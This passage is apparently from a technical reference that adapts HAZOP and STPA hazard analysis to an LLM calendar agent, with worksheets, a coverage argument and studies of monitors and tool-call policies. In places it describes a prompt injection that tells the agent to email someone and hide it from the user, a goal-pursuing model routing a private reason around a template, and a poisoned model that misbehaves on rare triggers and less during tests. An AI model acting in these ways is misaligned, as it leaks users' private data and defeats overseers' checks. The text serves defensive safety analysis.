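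An attacker also weakens the assumption that the rows are independent. In *Assessing Cyber Risks in Hydropower Systems Through HAZOP and Bow-Tie Analysis*, Frempong-Kore, Sahay and colleagues (2026) did a conventional HAZOP of a dam's spillway gate, with signals, setpoints and alarms among the parameters. One row covered a water level reading that is too low, and another covered missing alarms. They then considered an attacker who causes both at once. The controller keeps the gate closed because the level looks low, the operator hears no alarm, and the reservoir rises. The conventional safeguards include redundant level sensors, but if both sensors share a network, the attacker may be able to falsify both readings.

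A prompt injection can combine deviations in the same way. The text in the invitation might contain instructions to send an email and leave it out of the report to the user. If the worksheet lists the user reading that report as a safeguard, the same text causes the deviation and removes the safeguard. For any row that lists an attacker as a cause, the team should cross out safeguards that rely on the same model behaving properly.

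### Deviations in what the agent does

| Interface | Deviation | Cause | Consequence | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `send_email` call | "As well as" on content: Bob's email includes the title of the medical appointment | The model explains why the meeting moved | Bob learns private medical information | Fixed template with the meeting's title and its old and new times |
| `send_email` call | "Other than" on destination: the email goes to a different Bob | Two contacts share a first name | A stranger learns of the meeting, and the right Bob arrives at noon | Scaffold accepts only addresses on the event |
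| `send_email` call | "Before" on order: the notice goes out before the event changes | The model requests the email first, and the update then fails | Bob expects 3 pm and the calendar still says noon | Scaffold holds emails until the update succeeds |
| Memory write | "Other than" on content: the agent stores "Bob prefers afternoons", which is false | Bob accepted one afternoon meeting | Later runs keep moving his meetings to the afternoon | User confirms a note before the scaffold stores it |
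| Memory write | "As well as" on content: a note mentions the medical appointment | The model summarises the whole run | The appointment may turn up in an email weeks later | Notes with a few fixed fields and no free text |
| Reply to the user | "No" on content: the agent moves a meeting without asking | The model treats an earlier "yes" as covering later changes | The user misses a meeting | Scaffold requires approval for each update |
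| Reply to the user | "Other than" on content: the reply says that Bob has been told, but the email failed | The model overlooks an error message | The user has no reason to phone Bob | Scaffold adds its own list of completed calls |

The first row is the leak from Doshi and colleagues' example. Their requirement allows an email to include an event's title, so the intent has to specify which event. Bob may see the title of his own meeting, but not that of the appointment that displaced it. Doshi and colleagues handle this by hiding all of an event's details from anyone who isn't attending it. The same words can then be acceptable in one email and a leak in another, so the team has to judge content and destination together.

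They also extend the restriction to information derived from private details. An email saying that the user "has a clinic visit" would be a deviation even though it never repeats the title. People can easily recognise this, but software that searches for the title would miss it. A second language model could check the emails, but Doshi and colleagues point out that somebody must first anticipate the problem. They add that the checker may fail to identify the title as sensitive or may block harmless messages. The template in the table avoids these difficulties because the model no longer writes the text, but the emails then can't explain or negotiate anything.

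The wrong-recipient and wrong-order rows are simpler because the scaffold can compare an address with a list and record whether an update succeeded without interpreting what the model wrote.

The false memory takes longer to cause harm. Nothing else need go wrong in the run that stores it, and later runs read back exactly what the scaffold stored, so the read passes any check that covers only faithful retrieval. To catch the error at the read, a team also has to write an intent that the notes be true. Benchmarks have measured how such memories change an agent's later behaviour (see *Checking the worksheet against recorded agent failures*).

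Several entries in the cause column are guesses about the model. For example, the scaffold doesn't show whether the model mentioned the medical appointment to explain itself. The deviation, consequence and template would be the same if it had another reason.

### From 225 rows to a manageable number

Applying seven guidewords to each of three parameters (content, amount and destination) gives 21 combinations per interface. Two guidewords for timing and two for order bring the total to 25 per interface, or 225 across nine interfaces. The twelve rows in the two tables are about 5% of these.

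IEC treats the combinations as a matrix in which some cells stay empty, because not every combination gives a credible deviation. The study leader usually chooses the applicable ones before the team meets. For the `send_email` call, the first three parameters might look like this:

| Guideword | Content | Amount | Destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | The email is empty | Nobody gets an email | The address is missing or no longer works |
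| More | – | An attendee gets several copies | – |
| Less | – | Some attendees get no email | – |
| As well as | It mentions the medical appointment | – | An outsider gets a copy |
| Part of | It leaves out the new time | – | – |
| Reverse | It gives the old time as the new one | – | – |
| Other than | It describes a different meeting | – | It goes to the wrong Bob |

Some of the empty cells have no clear meaning, such as the reverse of an amount. Others would repeat an existing row. For example, the row for a copy sent to an outsider already covers "more" applied to destination. Of the timing and order guidewords, "late", "before" and "after" are worth keeping, but "early" can go because prompt notice is already part of the intent. That leaves 14 of the 25 rows. At the same rate, the nine interfaces would have 126 rows, and probably fewer, because the `list_events` call carries little more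 than a request. At ten minutes per row, this pruning reduces the meeting time for all nine from 37.5 hours to 21.

Guiochet's results suggest how much pruning can vary. Analysts using HAZOP-UML considered possible deviations in the messages of three robots. They gave an interpretation to 589 of 1,397 deviations (42%) for a mobile manipulator for factories, 163 of 676 (24%) for a walking aid for elderly patients, and 87 of 2,196 (4%) for an industrial co-worker that carries boxes of parts. Guiochet describes the three projects as similar in complexity, but each had a different analyst, so we can't tell from these figures whether the robots or the analysts account for the difference. A team should therefore record why it left a cell empty, so that someone else can challenge the decision.

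Each study took less than half a month of one person's work, with experts checking the results afterwards. For the walking aid, HAZOP-UML found every hazard that a preliminary workshop analysis had found, as well as others, such as the robot getting in the way of medical staff during an emergency. This is encouraging evidence that guidewords work on messages, though it comes from the method's developer and covers one robot. Guiochet acknowledges that nobody can formally prove the list of guidewords sufficient.

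Teams shouldn't rely on another field's results to decide which combinations of guideword and parameter to drop. In the factory robot's study, applying "as well as" to a message's arguments produced 71 deviations, and the analyst gave an interpretation to only two. Someone using those figures to prune the calendar agent's combinations might drop that one first, even though it covers both the injected instruction and the medical appointment in Bob's email. An extra value in a robot's command may do nothing, but an extra sentence in a model's context can change its next action, and an extra sentence in an email can disclose a secret.

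A team may also need to add rows. Guiochet's attributes include the condition on sending a message, with deviations such as treating the condition as true when it is false. Approval is one such condition for an agent. A team would more readily identify a scaffold that accepts "yes, but not Friday" as approval for Friday by using this attribute than by using the five parameters above.

### "Misinterpretation", "overconfidence" and "drift"

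IEC lets a team add guidewords if it settles on them before the examination starts. *A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems* (Chambers, 2025) proposes several for AI, including "misinterpretation", "overconfidence" and "drift". Chambers works in the science division of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, which funded the work. Chambers presented the proposal at a research conference, with a disclaimer that it doesn't necessarily reflect HSE policy. The proposal doesn't change existing HSE guidance.

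The example is a self-driving vehicle that carries materials around a factory, and an AI "black box" makes all its steering and speed decisions. Chambers excerpts five rows from what he calls a conceptual worksheet. The last column below restates each deviation in standard guidewords, applied at a point where data leaves the AI.

| Parameter and guideword | Chambers's deviation | The same event at an interface |
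|---|---|---|
| Sensor input, misinterpretation | The vehicle takes a reflective floor for open space | "Other than" on content: the map shows a blocked area as free |
| Training data quality, bias amplification | It detects some objects, such as dark ones, less well | "Part of" on content: the list of obstacles lacks the dark ones |
| Model confidence, overconfidence | It is too sure of its clearance and attempts risky manoeuvres | "Less" on amount: the planned path leaves too small a gap |
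| Algorithm state, drift | Its performance degrades and its movements become erratic | Any deviation that becomes more frequent over time |
| Feature importance, generalisation failure | It doesn't respond properly to a new arrangement of obstacles | "No" on content: the AI issues no usable steering command |

All five events can be observed outside the model, but most of the added words refer to possible faults inside the model or in its training. In the second row, for example, the guideword is "bias amplification" and the listed causes are undiversified and unbalanced training data, so the deviation already includes an explanation before the team starts looking for causes. A damaged camera could also leave dark objects off the list, but a team that began with "bias" might not think of it.

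Whether a team can record "overconfidence" as a deviation depends on the design. If a model outputs a confidence score, the team can compare its scores with how often it is right, and record scores that are too high under the guideword "more". The calendar agent outputs no such score. When it wrongly assures the user that Bob knows about the change, the team can record a false reply, but calling the reply "overconfident" would be a theory about why the model wrote it.

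"Misinterpretation" has a similar problem. A user writes "move it to 3" and the agent sets the meeting for 3 am. The model may have misread the request, the scaffold may have converted the time zone incorrectly, or the agent may have relied on a stored note that the user works nights. At the `update_event` call, all three causes produce the same deviation, "other than" on content.

"Drift" covers change across many events, which IEC's time guidewords don't readily prompt a team to consider because "early" and "late" each concern a single event. A team could apply it to recorded runs by asking, for example, whether the share of emails with private details has risen since the last review. This requires no assumption about the model's internal state.

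The case for Chambers's vocabulary is that it leads to different actions. "Dark objects are missing from the list" might lead a team to add a second sensor. "Bias amplification" leads Chambers to recommend training data with more unusual cases, which could prevent the error. A company that trains its own vision system can use that recommendation, but engineers who rent a language model usually can't retrain it, so most of their options are in the scaffold. For them, Chambers's words work better as a checklist for the cause column, after the team has described the deviation by what passes through the interface. HILLS, which examines learned components from the inside, has its own guidewords (see *Dividing the model itself into nodes*).

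### Intents that are hard to write

Some intents for the calendar agent are easy to state and check. The `update_event` call should name an existing event and give a start time earlier than the end time. An email should go only to people on the event, and the agent should change only calendars the user has permission to edit. Engineers have often already written these rules into a tool's schema (the definition of the arguments it accepts) or its access settings. Doshi and colleagues turn both of their requirements into rules for software to enforce (see *Deriving safeguards at tool calls, and the STPA alternative*).

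It is harder to write an intent for whether 3 pm is a good time for Bob's meeting. Doshi and colleagues note that scheduling conflicts often have no single solution, since people can delay, cancel or rearrange meetings. A team can write partial intents that give clear deviations, such as avoiding overlaps, staying within working hours and leaving high-priority meetings unchanged. A plan could satisfy all of these and still be poor, for instance by putting the meeting right after Bob's overnight flight. A row for "other than a good plan" wouldn't be much use, because the team would argue about what "good" means instead of looking for causes.

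For honesty, a team can similarly write a checkable intent about whether the reply is accurate, but not about whether the explanation is sincere. The intent for the reply is to report what the agent changed and sent, and the team can check the reply against the scaffold's log. If the user asks why the agent chose 3 pm, no such record exists. The model might answer that Bob prefers afternoons, which matches a note in memory, even though it would have chosen 3 pm without the note. Checking that answer would require knowing how the model reached its choice, which no interface shows.

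These difficulties grow with the agent's scope. Doshi and colleagues chose a narrow agent because wide scope makes precise safety requirements hard to articulate. A general assistant might have a tool that runs any program, with the intent "run code that helps the user". Almost any program could fit that description, so applying guidewords to it yields few clear deviations. A stricter intent, such as never deleting files outside one folder, lets the team write definite worksheet rows but doesn't cover whether the program does what the user wanted.

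When an intent requires judgement, the worksheet can at least specify who makes it. The intent for choosing a time could be that the user sees the proposed slot and everyone it affects, and approves it before the agent changes anything. A missing approval is then a clear deviation, as is a proposal that omits an attendee. The quality of the decision now depends on the user, who may approve a bad time without reading the details.

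Under IEC's instructions for choosing nodes, a team should divide the system into parts whose intent it can adequately define. The calendar agent's tool calls meet that condition, and its replies partly meet it. A general assistant's free-form answers mostly don't, and smaller nodes wouldn't help because the whole answer comes through one interface.

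## When a fault inside the model shows as a deviation at an interface

The worksheet rows for the calendar agent describe what crosses its interfaces, not what happens inside the model. The best argument that this is enough is that the model can only email Bob, move a meeting or store a note by returning text that the scaffold then carries out. Any harm from a fault inside the model must therefore cross an interface, and a team that has studied every interface should have a row for it.

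### The coverage argument

The following derivation is this reference's own. The calendar agent's interfaces are numbered from 1 to 9. A run is a list of nine values, (v₁, v₂, …, v₉), where vᵢ is everything that passed through interface i during the run. If the agent sent no email, the value at `send_email` is "nothing". In each worksheet row, the team marks a set of values at one interface as deviations. For example, in the row for "other than" on destination, the team marks every value of `send_email` that includes an address not on the event. *Coverage* means that every harmful run contains at least one marked value.

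Three conditions together are enough for coverage:

1. *Complete mediation*: every effect of the model on the world passes through an interface on the diagram.
2. *Visible harm*: if harm passes through those interfaces, at least one of the nine values is harmful by itself, whatever the other eight are.
3. *Precise intent*: from the written design intents, the team can tell these harmful values from normal ones, and it marks only the harmful ones.

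If the model harms someone during a run, complete mediation means that the harm went through the interfaces on the diagram. If harm is visible, one of the nine values is harmful whatever the others are. If the intents are precise, the team has marked that value, so the run contains a mark. A harmless run contains no marks, because such a value can't occur in it.

The derivation does not depend on how the model works. A misreading and a deliberate leak can produce the same words in the same email, so one HAZOP row covers both. But whether the three conditions hold depends on the particular agent, its diagram and its intents, and the calendar agent can violate each condition.

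### Paths that the diagram leaves out

Suppose the developers save everything the model writes, including its reasoning before each tool call, to a log that support staff at the user's company can read. In one run, the model writes that the user has an appointment for STD treatment at noon, then sends Bob a correct notice. All nine values are normal, but the user's colleagues in support can now read about the appointment. The engineer left the log off the diagram because it exists for debugging and no tool call leads to it.

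Any HAZOP has this limit. The 2001 edition of IEC's standard warns that a team considers only the parts that appear on the drawing.

Access control has a stricter version of this condition, called "complete mediation". *Governed MCP* (2026) uses the term in Saltzer and Schroeder's sense, meaning that no path may bypass the check. A HAZOP only needs every path to be on the diagram, with or without a check, but even listing the paths correctly is hard. *Governed MCP* describes an operating system that runs agents and checks their tool calls in its core. Its developer first claimed 123 paths from agent to system, all of them mediated, but withdrew the claim after a rebuilt test listed 59 paths and found mediation on 43. Six known gaps remained among the system calls, the requests that a program makes to the operating system. An engineer reading somebody else's agent framework will probably find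 the paths no easier to count.

An effect can also occur through an interface that the team associates with something else. Many calendar services email the attendees automatically when an event changes. If the model writes the reason for the move into the event's description, the calendar may email that reason to Bob, and the message would bypass any check on `send_email`. *CONTINUITY* (2026) describes a design in which protected actions need a signed permit. Its proof covers only actions that require the permit, so whoever deploys it must list the protected kinds of effect and route every equivalent interface through the check. The tests included a direct alternative path as a control, and the forbidden effect occurred there even though every permit mechanism on the normal path worked correctly. A HAZOP team can work in the same order by first listing the effects, such as "Bob receives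 an email", and then looking for every function that could produce each one.

For tools that run code, two systems work at the level where AgentSight records activity, and they can also block it. *Kairos* (2026) places its monitor on the host computer, where all input and output passes, and closes every other channel. *AgentBouncer* (2026) checks system calls while a tool runs, and can block a harmful call hidden in that execution while letting the rest proceed.

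Both come closer to complete mediation, but a team would struggle to write design intents at this level, because a system call that opens a file doesn't show whether the user wanted it opened. When a request falls outside *AgentBouncer*'s prepared profile, a language model decides whether it is necessary and safe for the task, so the check also depends on a model's judgement. *Kairos* excludes harm in the text of the agent's replies, so it wouldn't stop a false assurance that Bob knows about the move.

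### Values that are harmful only together

An agent moves Bob's meeting to 3 pm in one run and to 4 pm in another, and each time emails him the correct time. Both runs are harmless. In a third run, it moves the meeting to 3 pm but tells Bob 4 pm, and he misses it. Each value in the third run also occurs in a harmless one, so marking a value as a deviation at a single interface can't catch the third run without also flagging a harmless run. For such hazards, the 2001 edition of IEC's standard suggests fault trees or event trees, which show how events combine. NOPSEMA's *Hazard identification* (2022), guidance from Australia's offshore safety regulator, recommends allowing for combinations of failures even if they look highly unlikely. For agents, *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) describes conversations in which each turn exposes only part of an eventual harmful command.

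Whether an output is harmful can also depend on the model's input. The first requirement from Doshi and colleagues makes an exception for private details that the user authorises, so even an email containing the appointment's title isn't always harmful, and the team has to read the user's message as well to judge it. The tool's definition matters too, because the same call would leak nothing if `send_email` only saved a draft for the user to review.

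In *Agent Safety From Within*, Jiao and Anderson (2026) tested guard models, which judge whether an agent's behaviour is harmful, on pairs of examples that differed only in the definition of the called tool. The guards predicted no better than chance, although the information was present in the models' internal states. A simple classifier trained on those states averaged 80.7 on macro-F1, a measure of accuracy out of 100, across six benchmarks, while the strongest open guard averaged 62.3. A refined version of the classifier reached 86.2, but when the researchers left each benchmark out of its training in turn, its score fell to 65.7, against 61.1 for the strongest guard. A monitor with access to the whole interaction can thus detect more than one that reads a single call, but much of the advantage may disappear on unfamiliar cases.

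A team can often make the harm visible again by recording more at an interface. If the scaffold attaches the calendar's accepted time to each outgoing email, a mismatch between the email and the calendar becomes a deviation at `send_email` alone. The earlier row for an email sent before the update succeeds relies on such a comparison.

It is better for the scaffold to attach only the few facts that an intent mentions, such as the accepted time, the event's attendees and the user's approval. If it attached the whole history of the run to its last output, any harm in that history would be visible at one interface, but the team would be judging complete runs and would gain nothing from dividing the agent into nodes.

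### Intents that leave too much open

The intent for `send_email` rules out private details. This clearly excludes the title "STD treatment appointment", but it doesn't settle whether the agent may tell Bob that the user has "a personal appointment" at noon. One member of the team thinks this is ordinary courtesy, while another thinks Bob will guess the rest. If the team marks such emails, it will mark many harmless ones, but if it doesn't, it will miss some leaks.

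In *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane (2026) measured both kinds of error. They wrote 50 attacks in which a tool call used an argument that came from a trusted source but that the user had not authorised for that call. The calendar agent's email to the wrong Bob is similar, because his address comes from the user's own contacts. A check on each argument's source let all 50 attacks through. A stricter check, modelled on an earlier defence called CaMeL, stopped all 50 but also rejected 16 of 50 harmless tasks. Their system, INTENTFLOW, checks the arguments' sources and also compares the arguments with a contract describing what the user asked for. It stopped all 50 attacks. In a further 110 attacks on a live agent, the model proposed 17 corrupted calls, and INTENTFLOW blocked them all.

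These are small tests by the system's developers, but they show what a more precise intent can achieve for a recipient or a file. The body of an email is harder, since nobody can list the acceptable sentences in advance. *Kairos* argues more generally that a monitor often can't specify the user's intent beforehand. A monitor limited to yes or no must then err towards refusing legitimate work or towards releasing attacks. *Kairos* therefore also lets the monitor hold an effect while the agent continues, and tell the agent if it later refuses the effect. A calendar agent could use the delay to ask the user about the "personal appointment" email.

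A team that worried only about missed harm could give up on precision and mark every value as possibly incorrect. The 2001 edition of IEC's standard interprets "other than", for data, to mean that the data are incorrect. The calendar agent would then need only five rows, one for each outward interface (the email is incorrect, the reply is incorrect, and so on). Every harmful run would contain a marked value, so coverage would hold. It would hold even for the run in which the appointment reached the support staff through the log, because Bob's flawless email would also be marked.

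The team learns nothing from this. If one run in 1,000 is harmful, one *marked* run in 1,000 is harmful, so the marks don't help anyone choose which runs to examine. The team can't complete the row either, because the consequences of "the email is incorrect" range from a typing error to the disclosure of a medical secret, and no single safeguard suits both. The fixed template in the earlier worksheet came from a row that named the appointment's title. IEC likewise warns that a guideword that is too general may fail to focus the study.

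More specific rows are more useful, but they leave gaps. *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026) looks for such gaps in the benchmarks for agents' tool calls. It takes safety rules distilled from three existing benchmarks and generates 500 new test cases with a tool called SafeAudit. Across agents built on three small models from 2024, SafeAudit consistently found unsafe patterns that the rules didn't prevent, and it found more of them than two other methods did. The gaps were small in some test environments. A HAZOP team that claims full coverage should therefore be ready to show its rows and estimate how many harmless runs those rows would flag.

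### "Model error" in the cause column

Suppose the three conditions hold for the leaked title, and the team has a clear row for it. It still has to fill in the cause. In the earlier worksheet, the entry was that the model explains why the meeting moved, which was a guess. At least four different faults could produce the same email:

| Cause | In this case | Safeguard aimed at the cause | When it would recur |
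|---|---|---|---|
| Misread instruction | The user wrote "tell everyone what's going on", and the model took this to include the appointment | Ask the user before giving a reason | After similar wording |
| Wrong belief | The model takes Bob for a relative who already knows | Add each attendee's relationship to the event data | With people whom the data barely describe |
| Learned shortcut | Training rewarded emails that give a reason, so the model always gives one | A different model, or further training | Whenever a private event causes a move, so tests would soon show it |
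| Pursued goal | The model aims to settle conflicts fast, and people rarely argue with an embarrassing reason | Limits that hold even if the model looks for a way round them | When someone might object, and perhaps less often during tests |

A team that can't see inside the model will tend to write "model error" for all four, and would have little basis for choosing a safeguard. Asking the user a question deals with the misread instruction but does little about a false belief the model doesn't doubt. The pursued goal differs most from the rest. If a template stops the model from giving reasons by email, a model that explains itself out of habit won't look for another route, but one that uses the embarrassment to get its way might put the reason in the event's description. The template is the kind of local fix that IEC warns about in its 2001 edition. A deviation in one part may have its cause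 in another, and a local fix can leave that cause in place and still end in an accident. A team can avoid this by following each deviation through to the other parts, but IEC notes that teams often don't.

*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* similarly groups poor performance, misalignment and unreliability under one category, "agent failure". Its draft list of risks, however, has separate entries for a compromised model, objectives that don't match the user's goals, insufficient ability, and vague instructions. A HAZOP team could use these entries as prompts to record several causes instead of one.

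The team would still not know which cause lay behind a particular email, but experiments can narrow it down. The team could reword the user's request, describe Bob as a client in the event data, replace the medical appointment with a haircut, or block the email and see whether the model tries another route. If the model gives the haircut as a reason as readily as it gave the appointment, a habit of explaining becomes a more likely cause. Evidence from inside the model might narrow it down further (see *Dividing the model itself into nodes*).

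The cause also affects the likelihood, which can decide whether anyone acts on a row. Under the New South Wales Department of Planning's guidelines, a team records a problem only if its consequences and likelihood together warrant action, and may dismiss consequences whose causes are too improbable. *Defining the HAZOP Causes*, a handbook page from the HAZOP software vendor Cenosco, explains that each type of cause in its library comes with a frequency per year. No comparable figure exists for "model error", which combines causes that recur in different circumstances and at different rates, and a new model could change all of those rates at once.

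*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* gives the example of a company's hypothetical research agent, which starts with 38 applicable risks. The company keeps only those that score at least 3 out of 5 for impact and 4 out of 5 for likelihood, which leaves ten. Insufficient ability is among the ten, but a compromised model and insufficient alignment aren't. A low score on either scale is enough to drop a risk, so a team may drop one with severe consequences because it rates an unobserved cause as unlikely.

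### A fault in one run out of 10,000

Suppose the model leaks an appointment only when something rare triggers the behaviour, in 1 run out of 10,000. The chance that a single run shows no leak is 0.9999. For 1,000 independent test runs, the chance that none of them shows a leak is

0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905.

The team would finish its tests without seeing the behaviour about 90% of the time. It would need roughly 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If users start 10,000 runs a day, the agent will leak an appointment about once a day.

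Applying the guide word "as well as" to content leads the team to write the row without any test, but it doesn't give them a number for the likelihood. If the model leaked in 3 of every 1,000 runs on average, a test of 1,000 runs would still come out clean about 5% of the time. A clean result would be strong evidence against a rate of 1 in 100, but it could barely distinguish 1 in 10,000 from never.

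The assumption of independent runs is also optimistic. If the trigger is the name of one clinic and no test calendar includes it, the leak won't appear however many times the team repeats the tests. This matters most for a compromised model, which *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* describes as one that someone has deliberately poisoned so that it misbehaves under specific conditions. An attacker would choose a condition that testers are unlikely to try, but a tester who guesses the trigger may see the leak in the first run. The 90% figure therefore applies to triggers that turn up at random in tests as often as in use.

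### Whether the team needs the cause

A process engineer could object that ordinary HAZOPs stop at the component too. In ASEMS's fuel example, one cause of "more flow" is a rupture of the tanker hose or the transfer pipe, and the worksheet doesn't explain why the material failed. The safeguard is that hoses and pipework are rated for 7 bar while the pump produces at most 3. The recommended actions cover containing spilled oil and fighting a fire. If a component is found to be critical, the 2001 edition of IEC's standard suggests a separate FMEA of that item, which can examine why it fails.

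The objection is fair about the worksheet's form, since "model error" is no vaguer than "hose rupture". But engineers know what makes hoses burst, so they can keep the pressure below half of the rating. No equivalent rating exists for how unusual a calendar can be before a model mishandles it. Records of past failures can also give a failure rate for hoses of the same type, whereas a model may behave better during testing or fail in a different way after someone fixes the first fault. An FMEA of the model would also need a list of the ways it can fail, which Barrett and colleagues described as impossible for their coding agent.

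Some safeguards also work whatever the cause. A fixed template keeps the appointment out of Bob's email whether the model misread the request, mistook Bob for a relative or had a goal of its own. The scaffold's check on addresses also works regardless of why the model chose the wrong Bob. For this reason, Doshi and colleagues want software outside the agent to enforce its rules (see *Deriving safeguards at tool calls, and the STPA alternative*). Such a safeguard also removes most of the need to estimate a likelihood, because it blocks the same email whether the model attempts it in 1 run out of 10 or 1 out of 10,000. Where the consequences are severe and the check is easy to add, the team can reasonably leave "model error" in the column, assume that the error will happen, and add the check.

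This is the better reply, but it depends on the same three conditions as the coverage argument. The template fails if the reason can reach Bob through the event's description. The scaffold can check an address against a list, but it can't check whether 3 pm is a good time for Bob's meeting. The safeguards for that choice are a better prompt, another model's opinion or the user's approval, and how well they work depends on the cause. A user who reads each proposal will often catch a misread request, but may well approve a bad plan from a model that has learned which wording gets approval.

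## Deriving safeguards at tool calls, and the STPA alternative

A worksheet might include a safeguard that makes the scaffold accept only addresses listed on the calendar event. Before an engineer can program that check, someone has to decide which call it applies to, what information it needs, and what happens when a call fails it. Doshi and colleagues work through these decisions for their calendar agent. They start from the people the agent could harm, using an adapted form of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), but an engineer could also apply their later steps to a HAZOP row.

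### From stakeholders to specifications

The analysts first list the stakeholders. For the calendar agent, these are the user, who deals with it directly, and the other meeting attendees, who feel the effects of its actions. The analysts then identify what each stakeholder values and invert it into a loss. The user values privacy, so the loss is a leak of private information. Attendees value timely communication, so their loss is hearing late about a change. Next, the analysts ask what the agent could do to cause each loss, such as putting private information in an email. Finally, they decide which losses are important enough to address and write requirements for them. In this example, these are the two requirements behind the `send_email` intent, one on private details and one on prompt notice.

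A model may follow such requirements most of the time, but software can't test for "private" or "promptly". Doshi and colleagues therefore rewrite them as two specifications that refer to tool calls:

- Every detail of an event is private to anyone who isn't attending it, and information derived from a private detail is at least as private. Users may explicitly confirm privacy labels. Each `send_email` call must exclude data that is private to its recipient.
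- One `send_email` call to every attendee must directly follow each `update_event` call.

The first is an *information-flow constraint*, which limits where data can go. The second is a *temporal constraint*, which limits the order of calls. Rows from the HAZOP worksheet can become rules of the same two kinds:

| Worksheet row for `send_email` | Rule | What the check needs |
|---|---|---|
| "As well as" on content: Bob's email mentions the medical appointment | Refuse an email containing data private to its recipient | A privacy label on everything that went into the email |
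| "Other than" on destination: it goes to a different Bob | Refuse any address that isn't on the event | The event's attendees |
| "No" on amount: nobody gets an email | Require one email to each attendee after an accepted update | A log of calls and their results |
| "Before" on order: the notice goes out before the event changes | Hold the email until the calendar accepts the update | The same log |

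The scaffold already has the information it needs to enforce the last three rules. The first is much harder to enforce because the model wrote the email, and the scaffold has to determine what information the model used to write it.

### Labels for who may read what

Programmers have long used information-flow control to stop private data from leaking out of a program. They attach a label to each piece of data, and anything computed from that data inherits the label. For the calendar agent, the label could be the set of people who may read something. The medical appointment has the label {user}, and Bob's meeting has the label {user, Bob}. Only people in both sets may read a text that draws on both events:

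{user} ∩ {user, Bob} = {user}

Bob isn't in the result, so the scaffold refuses to send him the text.

The model reads both events in one context, and the scaffold can't determine which of them the model used. If it labels the email as though the model used both, even a flawless email to Bob gets the label {user}. Some of the systems that Doshi and colleagues survey pass on a label only when the data seems to have influenced the output, which requires a judgement about the model. Another option is to mask unrelated events before the model writes the email. The model then sees only Bob's meeting, and the email gets the label {user, Bob}.

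The model chose 3 pm because the appointment occupies noon. Under a strict reading, the new time is therefore derived from private information, and Bob may not learn it even with masking. The scaffold could treat the user's agreement to the move as permission to tell him. It would be riskier to let Bob read anything stored in his own event, because the model could then copy the reason for the move into the event's description and email it from there. To prevent this, `update_event` needs the same label check as `send_email`.

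The labels also have to come from somewhere. Tools connected through the Model Context Protocol can describe themselves only with a few optional hints. Doshi and colleagues propose requiring at least three labels:

- *Capability*: whether a tool can read, write or execute.
- *Confidentiality*: whether the data is sensitive.
- *Trust level*: whether a tool's output is verified or untrusted.

A policy can combine these labels, for example by blocking private data from any tool that writes to the outside world. If a label is "unsure", the policy can prompt the user. The trust label would help with the worksheet row for an instruction hidden in an invitation, since the scaffold could require approval for any address taken from untrusted text.

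These safeguards fail if a label is wrong. Doshi and colleagues expect companies to be able to trust the labels on their own tools, but say that an open market would need measures such as certified labels or a restriction to trusted vendors. Their first specification reduces the problem for the calendar agent because it depends on who attends an event, which a calendar can look up without having to determine whether the event's title is sensitive.

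### Blocking, requiring, allowing and asking

Doshi and colleagues want software outside the agent to intercept each tool call and apply one of four kinds of rule before the call runs.

| Tier | Effect | Example for the calendar agent |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | Refuses the call | Private data may not flow into `send_email` |
| Mustlist | Requires a call | Each attendee must get an email after an update |
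| Allowlist | Permits the call without asking | The first email to each attendee after an update |
| Confirmation | Asks the user | Whether an email should include private information |

A mustlist is harder to enforce than a blocklist because the software has to detect that a call is missing. It could then refuse every other call until the agent sends the emails, or send them itself from a template.

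The rules can also conflict. Doshi and colleagues suggest blocking `send_email` after `list_events` as an example of a conservative policy, which keeps event details out of emails. But the agent has to list the events to find a scheduling conflict, and once it has moved a meeting, the mustlist requires an email that the blocklist forbids. A team should therefore test its rules together, as well as check each one against the hazard it addresses.

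More permissive policies would mask unrelated events, allow emails that use approved templates, or ask the user only about recipients outside the company. Doshi and colleagues want to keep questions few because people who see too many stop paying attention. They would limit questions to decisions that could lead to an actual loss.

### What the Alloy check showed

To test the idea, Doshi and colleagues described the system in Alloy, a modelling language based on logic. Their description includes the execution steps, the tools, and the messages between them, with labels for confidentiality and integrity. It also defines hazardous conditions, such as `private_leak`, which is true when private data reaches an unauthorised tool. Alloy's analyser searches every sequence of steps, up to a fixed bound, for one that makes the condition true.

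Without policies, the analyser quickly found sequences in which private data leaked into an external email. With the policies and steps such as user confirmation in place, it found none. It still found safe sequences, including one in which the agent creates an event, reschedules it and emails the participants. This matters because a policy that refused every call would also prevent leaks.

The check covers only sequences within the bound. If the agent had long-term memory, it could store a note about the appointment in one run and email it a week later. An analyser would miss this if it searched only sequences too short to include both runs. A longer search would also miss it if the description kept the note's privacy label but the real scaffold dropped the label when storing the note.

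The analyser also examined a description in which the labels are correct and the tools do only what their definitions allow. If the real calendar emails attendees automatically, the agent has a path that is missing from the description. Doshi and colleagues had not yet built the software that would intercept calls, and they left it to later work to measure how many risky interactions it would cover and how often it would bother users. Their result supports the design of the rules, but they did not test a working agent.

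The first specification shows why Doshi and colleagues limit the approach to agents with a specific task. The specification works because every calendar event has a list of attendees, whereas a general assistant would need an equivalent list for every file, web page and message it reads. They argue that narrow agents are still useful to companies for jobs such as rescheduling meetings. For safety-critical or other high-stakes settings, they suggest giving agents very limited autonomy or not using them at all.

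### STPA's four steps

STPA analyses how a system controls something. A *controller* issues *control actions* to a *controlled process* and receives *feedback* from it. The controller's *process model* represents the process, and its *control algorithm* uses that model to choose actions. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) gives the example of a spacecraft whose legs vibrate as they deploy during descent, producing a touchdown signal. The computer treats the signal as a landing and disables the thruster, so the lander crashes without any component having to break.

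Leveson and Thomas (2018), in their *STPA Handbook*, set out four steps:

1. Identify the losses that stakeholders want to avoid, and the hazards, or states of the whole system, that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, with its controllers, control actions and feedback.
3. Find the *unsafe control actions*, meaning control actions that would lead to a hazard in a particular context.
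4. Write *loss scenarios* that explain why a controller would act unsafely, or why a safe control action would not have its intended effect.

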